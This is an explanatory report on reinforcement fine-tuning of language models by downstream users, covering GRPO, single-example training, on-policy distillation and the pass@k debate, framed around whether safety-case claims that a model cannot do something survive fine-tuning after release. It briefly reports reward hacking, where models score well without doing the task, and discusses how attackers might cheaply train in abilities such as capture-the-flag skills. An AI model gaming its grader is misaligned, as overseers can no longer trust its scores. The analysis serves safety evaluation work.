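# Data, compute and skill needed for reinforcement fine-tuning by downstream users

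## Reinforcement fine-tuning and the claim that a model cannot do something

Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) is further training of an existing language model. The model attempts a set of tasks, a grader (a program or another model) gives each answer a numerical score, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Large developers use RFT to improve reasoning. The Chinese company DeepSeek started from a base model, which had learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that RFT raised this model's average score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, from 15.6% to 77.9% without any worked solutions to imitate.

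People outside the developer can also do reinforcement fine-tuning. Some use a paid hosted service. Others download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy and modify, and run the training themselves. How many tasks and how much compute and skill they need matters to a firm that wants a model to read contracts better. It also matters for safety, because developers often defend releasing a model by arguing that it cannot do anything very dangerous, and further training can give a model abilities it lacked.

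### The inability argument

The claim that a model cannot do something usually forms part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Nuclear operators and railways wrote safety cases long before AI companies did. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) treats inability as the simplest argument such a case can contain, and states it as "the system is not capable of X, even absent any safeguards". *Safety Cases* (2024) uses the analogy of a robber and a diamond to distinguish inability from control. On a control argument, the robber will not steal the diamond because he is in jail. On an inability argument, he will not steal it because he is an infant, so the quality of the jail does not matter. But infants grow up, and an inability argument likewise fails if the system gains the capability.

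*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on claims of inability, and that later ones would need a different argument once models crossed dangerous thresholds. Such claims have remained in use. Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which outside reviewers examined in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), rests on the claim that the model cannot cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend.

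The evidence for an inability claim comes mostly from tests. Evaluators pick proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for the dangerous activity, and check that the model fails them. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) points out that this assumes the model performed as well as it could, so evaluators put work into elicitation, which means using better prompts, tools or fine-tuning to get a model to show abilities it already has. But the standard structure in *Safety Cases* also includes the premise that the model will remain incapable even as people modify it during deployment, which no test on release day can settle. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a stronger sample claim, that the system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used".

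Taken literally, the claim that a model cannot do something is too strong for any model, because someone with unlimited data and computing could train almost any ability into it. A sensible claim of inability therefore applies only up to some limit on the resources used to change the model, whether or not its writers state that limit. If someone can train in the missing ability after release while staying within the limit, the claim is wrong, even if every test result behind it was accurate.

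Goemans and colleagues accept something close to this when they say that elicitation effort should match the attacker. They write that limited effort may be enough for an unsophisticated attacker, but that evaluators should use the best methods available, including fine-tuning, for a sophisticated one. This is reasonable only if unsophisticated attackers cannot run the strong methods. Both they and the *Safety Cases* paper recommend a margin, so that a model must fall well short of the danger line. How wide the margin should be depends on how much ability a given amount of spending on training can add.

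Developers can try RFT themselves before release, but a failed attempt is only limited evidence that the model cannot do the task. *Safety Cases* ranks supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates written example answers, as the best available test of hidden ability, and treats a failed attempt at reinforcement learning as weaker evidence. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever rewarded behaviour the model happens to produce and does nothing directly to make it explore intelligently, so a second team with easier tasks or a better grader might succeed where the first did not. An attacker's runs can fail for the same reason.

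### Customers and holders of weights

A downstream actor is anyone, other than the developer, who uses or modifies a released model. For RFT, the most important fact about a downstream actor is whether they have the model's weights (its trained parameters).

In the hosted service described in OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide, the customer uploads prompts and defines a grader. OpenAI's platform samples the answers, scores them and updates the model, and the customer receives a name with which to call the new model. OpenAI screens the training file before the job starts. Afterwards it tests the new model in 13 categories of harmful content, from harassment to advice on illicit acts, and blocks deployment if too many answers in a category fail. These tests measure what the model will write, not whether it has become more capable in some field, so a rise in general programming ability,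 for example, would not by itself cause the model to fail.

The provider can also withdraw access to fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never run fine-tuning lost the ability to create fine-tuning jobs on 7 May 2026, and active customers lose it on 6 January 2027. The only model the RFT guide lists, o4-mini, is due to be shut down on 23 October 2026, along with its fine-tuned versions.

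The holder of an open-weight model faces no screening, content test or closing date. Goemans and colleagues note that nobody can effectively take such a model offline, since people can copy and redistribute it, and that a safety case for one therefore needs more foresight. The developer of a hosted model can still restrict access if the model becomes capable of harm. The safety case for an open-weight model rests almost entirely on the inability argument, which must hold even against training methods invented after the weights are released. However, the holder of the weights must find the hardware and do the engineering that a hosted service handles for its customers.

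### One training step

Much of the published work on RFT uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Each training step starts with a batch of graded tasks, each consisting of a prompt and whatever the grader needs to score an answer, such as the known solution to a mathematics problem. For each prompt, the model generates a group of rollouts, which are complete answers that differ because the sampling is random. When DeepSeek trained its reasoning model, it used 32 questions per step and sampled 16 answers to each, for a total of 512. The grader then scores the answers. When the score comes from an automatic check, such as a match with the known answer, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

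The algorithm next works out how good each answer was compared with the others in its group. This quantity is the advantage. For answer *i* with score r_i,

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the scores in the group. Suppose the model gives eight answers to a problem and two are correct, with a score of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Other mixtures give other weights:

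| Correct answers out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

The top and bottom rows matter most here. When all eight answers are wrong, or all eight right, every score equals the mean and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) explains, so that the advantage comes out as zero. The model has spent eight answers' worth of computing and the comparison has taught it nothing. (The same paper notes that results depend on which convention for the standard deviation a program uses. Dividing by seven instead of eight when averaging the squared deviations turns +1.73 into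 +1.62.)

A lone success, however, is strongly reinforced. GRPO amplifies what the model already does occasionally, and how often a group contains both successes and failures depends on the model's success rate before training. OpenAI tells customers that reinforcement fine-tuning cannot improve a model with a 0% success rate and will not help one already at the maximum score.

A model that never succeeds gives right-or-wrong grading nothing to reinforce, which would support an inability argument, but an evaluation seldom establishes a success rate of zero. A model that succeeds in 2% of independent attempts will fail ten in a row about four times out of five. Graders can also give partial credit. One sample grader in the OpenAI guide gives scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so eight imperfect answers can still receive different scores. The model then learns whatever the partial credit rewards.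 DeepSeek gave points for correct answers and also for following a set format, so a group of eight wrong answers could still produce an update that taught formatting but no mathematics.

Once the advantages are computed, the algorithm raises the probability of every token (a word or a piece of one) in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative one. The clipped update limits how much a single batch of answers can change the model. For each token, the algorithm computes the ratio of its probability under the new parameters to its probability under the parameters that produced the answer. If the limit is 0.2, the training objective stops rewarding further increases for a token in a good answer once the ratio reaches 1.2, and further decreases for a token in a bad answer once it falls below 0.8. A separate penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the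 model. DeepSeek found that setting the clipping limit too low discarded the learning signal from many tokens and made the model worse, while setting it too high risked instability. The company chose 10 for its first main stage, which is a very loose limit in practice.

GRPO needs less memory than proximal policy optimization, the older algorithm it modifies, which matters especially to people with little hardware. Proximal policy optimization trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to estimate the score an answer is expected to get. GRPO uses the group mean instead, which takes no extra memory. Two runs reported as GRPO may differ slightly, because implementations average over tokens in different ways. The original version averages over the tokens within each answer and then over answers, so a long answer counts the same as a short one. According to *PrAg-PO* (2026),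 popular training libraries such as TRL and verl now average over all tokens at once, which gives long answers more weight.

### Scoring answers instead of writing them

Supervised fine-tuning needs somebody to supply the answers. It takes both questions and answers from a fixed dataset and trains the model to imitate every answer equally. *DeepSeekMath* contrasts this with GRPO, which takes only the questions from the dataset. The current model generates the answers, and each answer's score determines whether training makes it more or less likely.

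A downstream actor who uses supervised fine-tuning on hard problems needs example solutions or someone who can produce them. With RFT, they instead need a way to recognise a solution, which is far easier for some tasks. In the capture-the-flag exercises on which Goemans and colleagues build their cyber template, for example, the solver must find a string hidden in a target system. A program can check whether the solver has found it, so the exercises are convenient for training as well as testing. Goemans and colleagues worry that a nation state might have better example solutions than the evaluators and so get more out of fine-tuning, but an attacker who uses RFT on tasks like these does not need example solutions.

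The advantage shrinks when answers are hard to check. If only a laboratory test or a specialist can confirm that an answer is correct, graders are as scarce as the solutions were. OpenAI advises customers to check that qualified experts working independently reach the same answers, and to make tasks hard to guess, because rewarding a lucky guess also rewards the bad reasoning behind it.

RFT also takes more compute per task, since the model has to generate all those answers before it can learn from any of them. OpenAI's guide includes the log of a real job with 20 steps. In one step, the model produced about 500 answers, averaging 3,330 reasoning tokens each, which took 12 minutes.

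### Data, compute and skill

A downstream actor who wants to make a model more capable faces three barriers: data, compute and skill. The data barrier is the number and quality of graded tasks the training needs, along with a usable grader. The compute barrier is the processing the run uses, usually given in GPU-hours (one graphics processor used for one hour). It grows with the number of steps, the number of answers per step and the length of the answers. It does not depend directly on the number of distinct tasks, because a run can reuse the same task any number of times.

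Skill is harder to quantify. It includes choosing tasks that the model sometimes gets right, setting quantities such as the clipping limit, and noticing when a run has gone wrong. It also includes writing a grader that resists reward hacking, in which the model gets a high score without doing the task the score was meant to measure. Professionals struggle with reward hacking too. DeepSeek chose not to use a trained model as the grader for its reasoning tasks because it had seen reward hacking with such graders in large runs.

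Reinforcement fine-tuning that needs little of one resource can need a lot of another. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a single mathematics problem for training, but it sampled 1,024 answers at every step and chose the problem by ranking 1,209 candidates with a 500-step training run, though many lower-ranked problems worked as well. A hosted service does most of the engineering for the customer, but it also inspects the data and decides who may train. Someone who knows how to design partial credit can get a training signal from tasks on which a cruder grader would return only zeros. An attacker with money for processors, however, may not know how to grade the task. An inability claim that states its limit only in dollars, or only in training examples, therefore doesn't cover an attacker who has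 little of that resource but plenty of the others.

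## Training on a single example

Wang and colleagues tested how small the training set for reinforcement fine-tuning could be, and reduced it to one problem. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small base model for mathematics from Alibaba, and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. The main one was MATH500, a set of 500 problems from school mathematics competitions. Before training, the model solved 36.0% of MATH500 and averaged 17.6% over the six benchmarks. After training on one algebra problem, it solved about 74% of MATH500 and averaged 35.0% over the six. Training on a single geometry problem instead gave an average of 35.7%, and training on the full pool of 1,209 problems that both came from gave 35.9%.

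If training on one graded task always works as well as training on 1,209, there is almost no data barrier, and no inability argument can rely on attackers having too few tasks. Whether this holds depends on what the model's 17-point gain consisted of and on how much other models gain from the same training.

### The training run

The algebra problem asks how fast the wind must blow to exert a given pressure on a sail, when the pressure varies with the area of the sail and the cube of the wind speed. The last step is to take the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7, although the answer key has 12.8. The untrained model usually got as far as the cube root. It answered 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8% of 128 attempts and 12.8 in 6.3%, and the other attempts gave various other values.

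To train on this problem alone, Wang and colleagues filled each batch with 128 copies of it and sampled eight answers to each copy. An answer scored 1 if it matched the key and 0 otherwise. GRPO compares answers only within each group of eight, so a group whose answers all score 0 provides no training signal. At a success rate of 6.3%, about 40% of groups contain at least one answer that matches the key, so about 50 of the 128 copies could provide a signal at the first step. With one copy per step, most of the early steps would have had no signal.

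The training objective also included a small entropy bonus, which rewards the model for varying its choice of words. GRPO does not require this bonus, but the bonus explains some of the odder results below.

Wang and colleagues saved a copy of the model every 20 steps and reported averages from the copy that did best on the six benchmarks. Choosing a copy by its test results slightly inflates the score of every trained model, including the one trained on 1,209 problems. Small gaps between averages also mean little, because the untrained model scored 17.6% as downloaded and 19.6% after the training program had saved it at a different numerical precision. Given that difference, the averages were about the same after training on either of two problems alone (35.0% and 35.7%), both together (36.6%), the pool of 1,209 (35.9%) or a separate set of 7,500 (36.7%).

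Some of the improvement carried over to other subjects. On ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science, training on the geometry problem raised the model's score from 48.0% to 55.8%, while training on the 1,209 mathematics problems instead lowered it to 42.2%.

### Which problems work

Wang and colleagues ranked the problems in the pool using a 500-step run, which made roughly fifty passes over the pool. They ordered the problems by the variance of the model's success rate across those passes, reasoning that the algorithm can learn more from a problem whose success rate changes a lot. The algebra problem ranked first and the geometry problem thirteenth.

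The ranking turned out to matter very little. If it had mattered, anyone who wanted to train on one example would first have needed the whole pool and a long training run to choose it, which would defeat the purpose. Wang and colleagues trained on 14 problems individually, including some from the middle and bottom of the list, and 12 of them raised the MATH500 score by between 28 and 38 points. The last-ranked problem raised the score by 36.2 points, more than the second-ranked problem did. The problem's subject didn't matter much either. A model trained on one number theory problem solved 66.1% of the number theory questions in MATH500, while a model trained on a precalculus problem solved 82.3% of those same questions.

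In both failures, the model almost never produced the listed answer, in one case because the key was wrong and in the other because the problem was too hard. Training on these problems still gave gains of 18 and 9 points, even though every answer in a group of eight wrong answers has an advantage of zero. The entropy bonus seems to be responsible. When Wang and colleagues removed the score and trained on the bonus alone, MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 63.4% in 20 steps, though training for longer ruined the model by making its output random. Since the model gained 27 points without anyone grading its answers, it was evidently held back by something easy to fix.

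Selection starts to help when training uses a few more problems. On the 7-billion-parameter version of the same model, training on 16 top-ranked problems gave an average of 42.5%, compared with 40.2% for either 16 random problems or the sail problem alone.

### Gains after the problem is solved

The model learned to solve its one training problem almost every time within 100 steps, but its test scores kept rising after that. With the sail problem, the six-benchmark average rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540, and with the geometry problem it rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000.

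Wang and colleagues point to the entropy bonus to explain how the model keeps learning from a problem it can already solve. A group of eight correct answers teaches the model nothing, but the bonus keeps the answers varied enough that it sometimes gets one wrong, and GRPO penalises a lone wrong answer heavily. Without the bonus, the average improved little after about step 150. They conjecture that the bonus pushes the model to try new ways of writing out a solution, while the score pushes down those that spoil an answer it could already get.

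Very long runs eventually overfit. After about 1,400 steps on the sail problem, and well over a million sampled answers, the model's solutions to it became an unreadable mixture of languages that still contained the correct calculation. Its solutions to the test problems stayed readable, and the model scored 74% on MATH500.

### Format and prompting

Most of the gain on MATH500 came early. The model trained on the sail problem had reached 69.8% by step 60, and the next 1,800 steps added about four points. Over those first 60 steps, the share of its responses with a final answer in the required box, which the benchmark's grading program looks for, rose from 59.6% to 97.4%.

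The untrained model often failed to reach an answer at all, and in as many as 40% of its responses to MATH500 it ended up repeating itself. Few of its failures were correct answers put in the wrong place. When Wang and colleagues had a second language model look for the correct answer anywhere in the response, the untrained model scored 35.8%, practically the same as with the marking program.

To see how much of the improvement came from fixing this, Wang and colleagues changed the grader to score 1 for any response containing a final answer the program could find, right or wrong. Training on the sail problem with this grader took the model to 65.4% on MATH500 and 29.2% on average, compared with 72.8% and 35.0% when the problem was graded for correctness. Rewarding the form of the answer was therefore enough for 11.6 of the 17.4 points gained on average, or two-thirds. Training on the pool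 of 1,209 problems gave similar averages, 28.7% with the format grader and 35.9% with the correctness grader, so one problem could match 1,209 partly because training on the larger set also mostly taught the model to finish its answers.

The last third of the gain depends on the problem. When Wang and colleagues trained the model on just the final step of the sail problem, "calculate the cube root of 2,048", the average was only 30.0%. They suggest that the full problem helps because it takes several steps of reasoning, which leaves more room for variation.

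Prompting is another way to use a single example. Wang and colleagues put the sail problem and a solution the model had written in the prompt, without changing any of the model's parameters. They did this with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter model in the same family.

| Six-benchmark average | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| No example | 17.6% | 22.4% |
| Four standard examples in the prompt | 18.0% | 21.7% |
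| Sail problem in the prompt | 25.5% | 37.4% |
| Training on the sail problem | 35.0% | 40.2% |

For the larger model, the prompt alone added 15.0 points, compared with 17.8 from training, and the prompted model beat the trained one on three of the six benchmarks. For the smaller model, the prompt added less than half as much as training. An evaluator who tested the 7B model with a bare question, or with the four examples in Alibaba's evaluation program, would have badly underestimated it. One who happened to try the sail problem would have found most of the missing ability in an afternoon. Part of the apparent danger from cheap training is therefore a weakness in elicitation, which evaluators can correct before release.

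### Models that already follow instructions

Few downstream actors have much reason to start from a base model. The model in OpenAI's fine-tuning guide, o4-mini, already follows instructions, and people who download weights for practical use will usually want a version that finishes its answers. Such a model has less to gain from format repair. Wang and colleagues trained several kinds of model on the sail problem, and the gains varied greatly.

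| Model | Before | One problem | 1,209 problems | Share of the larger gain from one problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (base) | 17.6% | 35.0% | 35.9% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | 22.4% | 40.2% | 42.8% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (general base) | 2.0% | 15.0% | 22.0% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4% | 44.3% | 49.1% | 59% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5% | 19.0% | 19.8% | 65% |
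| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 35.6% | 37.1% | 38.2% | 58% |

Training on one problem works about as well as training on 1,209 only for the two mathematics base models. For the other models, one problem gives about 60% of the gain from the full pool. The two instruction-tuned models at the bottom gained little even from the full pool. Each gained 1.5 points from one problem, which is small enough that picking the best saved copy could explain part of it. The Llama model's runs also began to deteriorate within 200 steps.

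Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct (last row) is Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of the model that Wang and colleagues started from. It scores 35.6% with no further training, slightly more than the base model scores after training on the sail problem. A downstream actor could therefore have reached that level of performance by downloading the Instruct model, without doing any training.

Evidence from newer models supports the same conclusion. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI-Math*, trained instruction-tuned models from Alibaba's Qwen3-VL family, which handles images as well as text, on one mathematics problem each. They shortlisted the problems, out of 243, that the model solved unreliably, and picked the one on which its attempts disagreed most. The 8B model's average over four benchmarks rose from 53.23% to 54.16%, compared with 53.31% after training on a random problem from the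 same shortlist. The 4B model gained 0.22 points and the 2B model lost 0.04. One of the benchmarks has only 30 questions, so a single extra correct answer on it moves the average by 0.83 points. None of these changes is clearly more than noise. After training, the 4B model solved its own training problem in only 1 of 16 attempts, down from 5.

Cui and colleagues used a much lighter method than Wang and colleagues. They sampled 16 answers at each step and trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. A heavier run might have achieved more. When they trained on three problems in succession, choosing each new one after the model had changed, the 8B model gained 1.79 points, the 4B gained 0.36 and the 2B gained 2.15.

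The claim that one example suffices is accurate for a base model that has seen a great deal of mathematics but is bad at delivering answers. It refers to the number of distinct problems in the final run, not to effort. Wang and colleagues say their method saves no computing and may need more. One example also can't teach a model a new field. A question about a sail contains almost nothing that would help with a question about probability, so a model that improves on both must already have had most of what it needed. Wang and colleagues tested no model larger than 7B and did not train on any programming tasks.

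These results offer mild reassurance that training on one example would not undermine an inability claim about an instruction-tuned model. They are weaker evidence about training in general. Training on the pool of 1,209 problems also did little for the two instruction-tuned models in the table, but more or better-chosen tasks might still improve such models.

### Choosing or writing a better example

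Several groups have since tried to get more out of a single example. In *One Sample to Rule Them All*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked whether training on one problem could improve a model in subjects other than mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose base model, for 140 steps. Each batch held 128 copies of one problem, as in the earlier experiment, but they sampled 16 answers per copy. They tested the model on questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology, engineering and other fields.

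| Training data | Average over subjects |
|---|---|
| None | 6.4% |
| About 8,000 mathematics problems | 19.5% |
| 1,389 selected mathematics problems | 25.0% |
| One mathematics problem (seven tried) | 23.8% to 29.2% |
| One synthetic problem | 30.8% |

The synthetic problem asks how many photons of violet light it takes to break every hydrogen bond in a short piece of DNA, so it draws on biology, chemistry and physics. (The answer key gives 2, but by the constants in the question, two photons fall about a quarter of one per cent short, so the answer is slightly wrong, as in the sail problem.) Li and colleagues had three leading models write a large number of such problems and kept answers on which those models agreed. Another model then listed the mathematical skills that each problem required, and they picked the problem with the widest range. Producing this one example took a good deal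 of work by stronger models, and the gain was small, since an ordinary prealgebra problem reached 29.2%, only 1.6 points lower.

The size of the jump from 6.4% is somewhat suspect. The untrained model scored 5.1% in biology, and random guessing ought to have done better, since many of the test questions are multiple choice with up to ten options. A model that scores below chance is mostly failing to give a usable answer, which a format reward fixes. Prompting again recovered a large part of the gain. With a solved algebra problem in the prompt, the untrained model averaged 19.4%, the same as the model trained on 8,000 problems.

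The single problem's advantage over both larger sets is more interesting, because training on any of the three could have repaired the format. On mathematics questions, the synthetic problem and the 1,389 selected ones gave nearly the same score (38.3% and 38.0%). The single problem did better in the other subjects, where, according to Li and colleagues, the models trained on the larger sets did worse because they had overfitted to mathematics, the only subject in those sets. A thousand questions in physics and biology would have been a tougher comparison, and a more relevant one for an actor who wants to improve a model in those fields.

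"One-shot" can also mean training on one problem per step, with the choice of problem changing during the run. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Resource-Efficient Reinforcement for Reasoning Large Language Models via Dynamic One-Shot Policy Refinement*. At each step, their method draws a batch of problems from a pool that can be large, has the model answer each problem once, and updates a running record of how much each problem's scores vary. It then selects the problem with the most variable scores, with a bonus for problems that it has seldom picked and on which the model's output is uncertain. Only that problem gets a full group of answers, so for a batch of K problems and groups of G answers, the number of answers per step falls from K × G to G + (K − 1).

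Zhang and colleagues also compared pools of different sizes on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Training on 16, 128, 256 or 1,209 problems led to nearly the same accuracy on two benchmarks, while training on 8 led to lower accuracy. This seems to conflict with the finding that one or two problems are enough for the same model. The choice of problems and the length of the runs could both explain the difference, since Wang and colleagues' best results with one or two problems took between 1,500 and 2,000 steps. Either way, an actor with 16 usable problems is more likely to succeed than an actor with one.

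Their paper offers a theoretical argument as well. If ε is the gap between the model's expected score and the best achievable score, and ε′ is the gap that one is willing to accept, then the number of updates needed grows only as

N = O(ln(ε / ε′))

so that each halving of the remaining gap costs about the same number of updates. Zhang and colleagues present this as a bound on how much data training requires. But the proof counts updates, and it assumes that each update points, on average, in the direction that would improve the model across the whole range of tasks. Updates from fresh problems drawn at random would satisfy that assumption. Updates from the same problem a thousand times over generally would not, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that a single example will do.

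### One prompt and a stronger teacher

In on-policy distillation, a single prompt goes further than it does in reinforcement fine-tuning, because a second model supplies the guidance. A student model writes answers, and a teacher model, which is better at the task, reads along and gives its own probabilities for every token. Developers of several leading open-weight models now use the method alongside reinforcement learning. In its simplest form, the advantage of each token is

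A = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 0.2. If the teacher would have given it 0.4, the advantage is log 2, or +0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher would have given it 0.1, the advantage is −0.69. The student gets a correction at every token without needing an answer key, whereas reinforcement fine-tuning gives one score for the whole answer.

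Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II*, trained a student model on a single mathematics problem, sampling 64 answers at each step. The student was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and the teacher was a further-trained model of the same size and family. After 300 steps, the student averaged 68.5% on three benchmarks, compared with 69.8% for a student trained on the full set of about 17,000 problems. Training on the single problem produced 87% of the gain from the full set. By step 1,000 the gap had widened, with the single-problem student at 68.4% and the full-set student at 72.1%. In programming, following instructions and using software tools, training on one prompt closed between 64% and 73% of the gap between student and teacher.

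The difficulty of the problem made hardly any difference. Fu and colleagues tried one problem the student solved in all eight trial attempts, one it solved in four and one it never solved, and all three worked. The unsolved problem would have been useless under right-or-wrong grading. They also ran reinforcement learning on the same prompt. It stopped providing a training signal once the model was solving the problem nearly every time, and distillation gained more than twice as much over 1,000 steps.

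They attribute this to the student learning from the situations it gets into while writing, since one prompt leads to a great many situations. They took the partial answers that arose during training on the full set, sorted them into 200 clusters according to the teacher's internal representations, and counted how many clusters a smaller set of prompts could reach. One prompt reached 71.5% of them. Sixteen varied prompts reached 98.9%, and training on them matched the results of the full set. Templates with no problem in them worked nearly as well as real questions, apparently because they were enough to start the student reasoning.

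The same student model appears in the table of Wang and colleagues' results above, and its scores depend a lot on test conditions. Wang and colleagues cut off its answers at 8,192 tokens. On MATH500 and AMC 2023, another competition benchmark, the model averaged 66.0% before training on the sail problem and 74.8% after. Fu and colleagues allowed answers of up to 31,744 tokens, and the model averaged 77.1% on the same two benchmarks with no further training. The two groups sampled and marked answers somewhat differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, a good part of what the model learned from the sail problem seems to have been to finish within the limit.

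To use distillation, an attacker needs a suitable teacher. It must be better at the task than the student, share the student's vocabulary and expose its probabilities for each token, so the attacker usually needs its weights. The teachers in these experiments were about the same size as their students and had already received the training that the students lacked. An attacker who has such a teacher can use it directly, and distillation can't supply an ability that no available model has. The method could be more useful to someone who wants to combine several specialised models in one. Fu and colleagues tested this with a different teacher for each field, and 16 varied prompts per field were enough to match training on the full datasets.

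## Whether training on little data adds ability or releases it

OpenAI warns customers that reinforcement fine-tuning works only on tasks the model already solves some of the time. The training may therefore only make the model reliable at things it could already do occasionally, without teaching it anything new. Researchers have argued about this since 2025. The answer matters to developers who want to know, before releasing a model, what other people could fine-tune it to do.

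### How often a group of answers gives a signal

Suppose that the model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, and that GRPO samples G answers to it. The chance that all G answers are right is p^G, and the chance that all are wrong is (1 − p)^G. Every advantage is zero in both cases, so the chance that the group gives any signal is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Success rate p | Groups of 8 with a signal | Answers per useful group | Groups of 64 with a signal | Answers per useful group |
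|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 8 | 100% | 64 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 14 | 99.9% | 64 |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 104 | 47% | 135 |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1,004 | 6.2% | 1,032 |

When p is small, the chance that a group of G answers is useful is about G × p, so the model must write about 1/p answers for each useful group. Larger groups don't reduce this number, because they raise the chance of a success and the number of answers by about the same factor. The number falls quickly once training starts to work, and a model whose success rate has risen from 0.1% to 1% needs a tenth as many answers for its next useful group. A hard task therefore needs the most answers per useful group at the start, when a run that will eventually succeed looks the same as one that won't.

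The formula describes a single task, so an average over many tasks can mislead. Suppose a model averages 1% on 1,000 tasks. If it always solves ten of them and never solves the rest, no group will ever give a training signal. If it instead solves twenty of them half the time and never solves the rest, those twenty will give a signal at nearly every step. A downstream user who finds those twenty and discards the others has an efficient training set.

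### Getting the first successes

The crudest remedy is to keep sampling until an answer succeeds. Yan, Schwing and Wang (2026), who were looking for a more efficient method, note in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* that some leading algorithms do this and that it can triple the computing on average. Other remedies need less computing but more data or skill.

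One approach is to train on easier tasks first. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) sort mathematics problems by how many attempts the model needs to succeed once, from one to more than 256. If most of the problems are beyond the model, they keep the easy ones so that each batch still contains something to learn from. As the model improves, they sort the problems again and drop the easy ones. This requires a lot of sampling, because the model makes 256 attempts at each problem three times over. The method also needs problems with a smooth range of difficulty. School mathematics has these, but in many fields somebody would have to write the easier tasks and make sure they lead towards the hard ones.

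Partial credit can also produce a training signal if it rewards the right thing. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to pick the largest set of non-overlapping activities from a list of start and end times. The textbook method is to sort the activities by finishing time, then repeatedly take the next one that fits. Giving credit for each correct item at the beginning of the answer worked about as well as all-or-nothing grading. But when Alam and Rastogi gave credit for the sorting step, the model learned to give the sorted list as its answer, and its accuracy fell to almost zero. The model recovered if they switched to grading the final answer after ten updates. If they switched after thirty, it could no longer improve even on its training problems. Because sorting is a sensible step to reward, someone who hadn't looked at the outputs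 might have concluded that the task was beyond the model.

Expert demonstrations also help. Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on about 46,000 problems that came with answers only, and added 128 randomly chosen problems with full written solutions. The average score over six mathematics benchmarks was 39.8% without the solutions and 42.4% with them. Two other random draws of 128 also beat the baseline, scoring 41.3% and 41.2%. The gain was small and depended on how they mixed imitation with reinforcement learning. Simply imitating the 128 solutions alongside the main training gave 39.9%, and four published methods for combining the two scored between 37.6% and 40.5%. Good demonstrations can also be expensive. Yan and colleagues point out that it took 1,000 people with graduate degrees to write the 2,500 questions of one difficult benchmark, and those came with only brief explanations.

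### What the untrained model can do in 256 attempts

The most influential argument that RLVR only releases ability uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If training adds ability, the trained model should solve problems that its starting model cannot solve in any number of attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, using models that other groups had trained, most with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each trained model and its starting model the same prompts and hundreds of attempts per problem.

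The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the starting models caught up somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts, then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the starting 32B model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than the trained one did. In Yue and colleagues' own training run, the model's single-attempt success rate on its 2,000 training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems it could solve in 256 attempts fell. The training had concentrated the model on solutions it already found fairly often, so it became less likely to find some of the rarer ones.

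Lucky guesses could explain part of this result. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. The untrained model had found at least one properly reasoned solution to 24 of 25 such problems from GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, and to five of six from AIME. The curves also crossed in programming, where a program has to pass a set of tests and guessing is close to useless.

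They also report that the untrained model would have been quite likely to write the trained model's solutions, but this evidence is weaker because they checked only two problems, with 16 solutions from each model.

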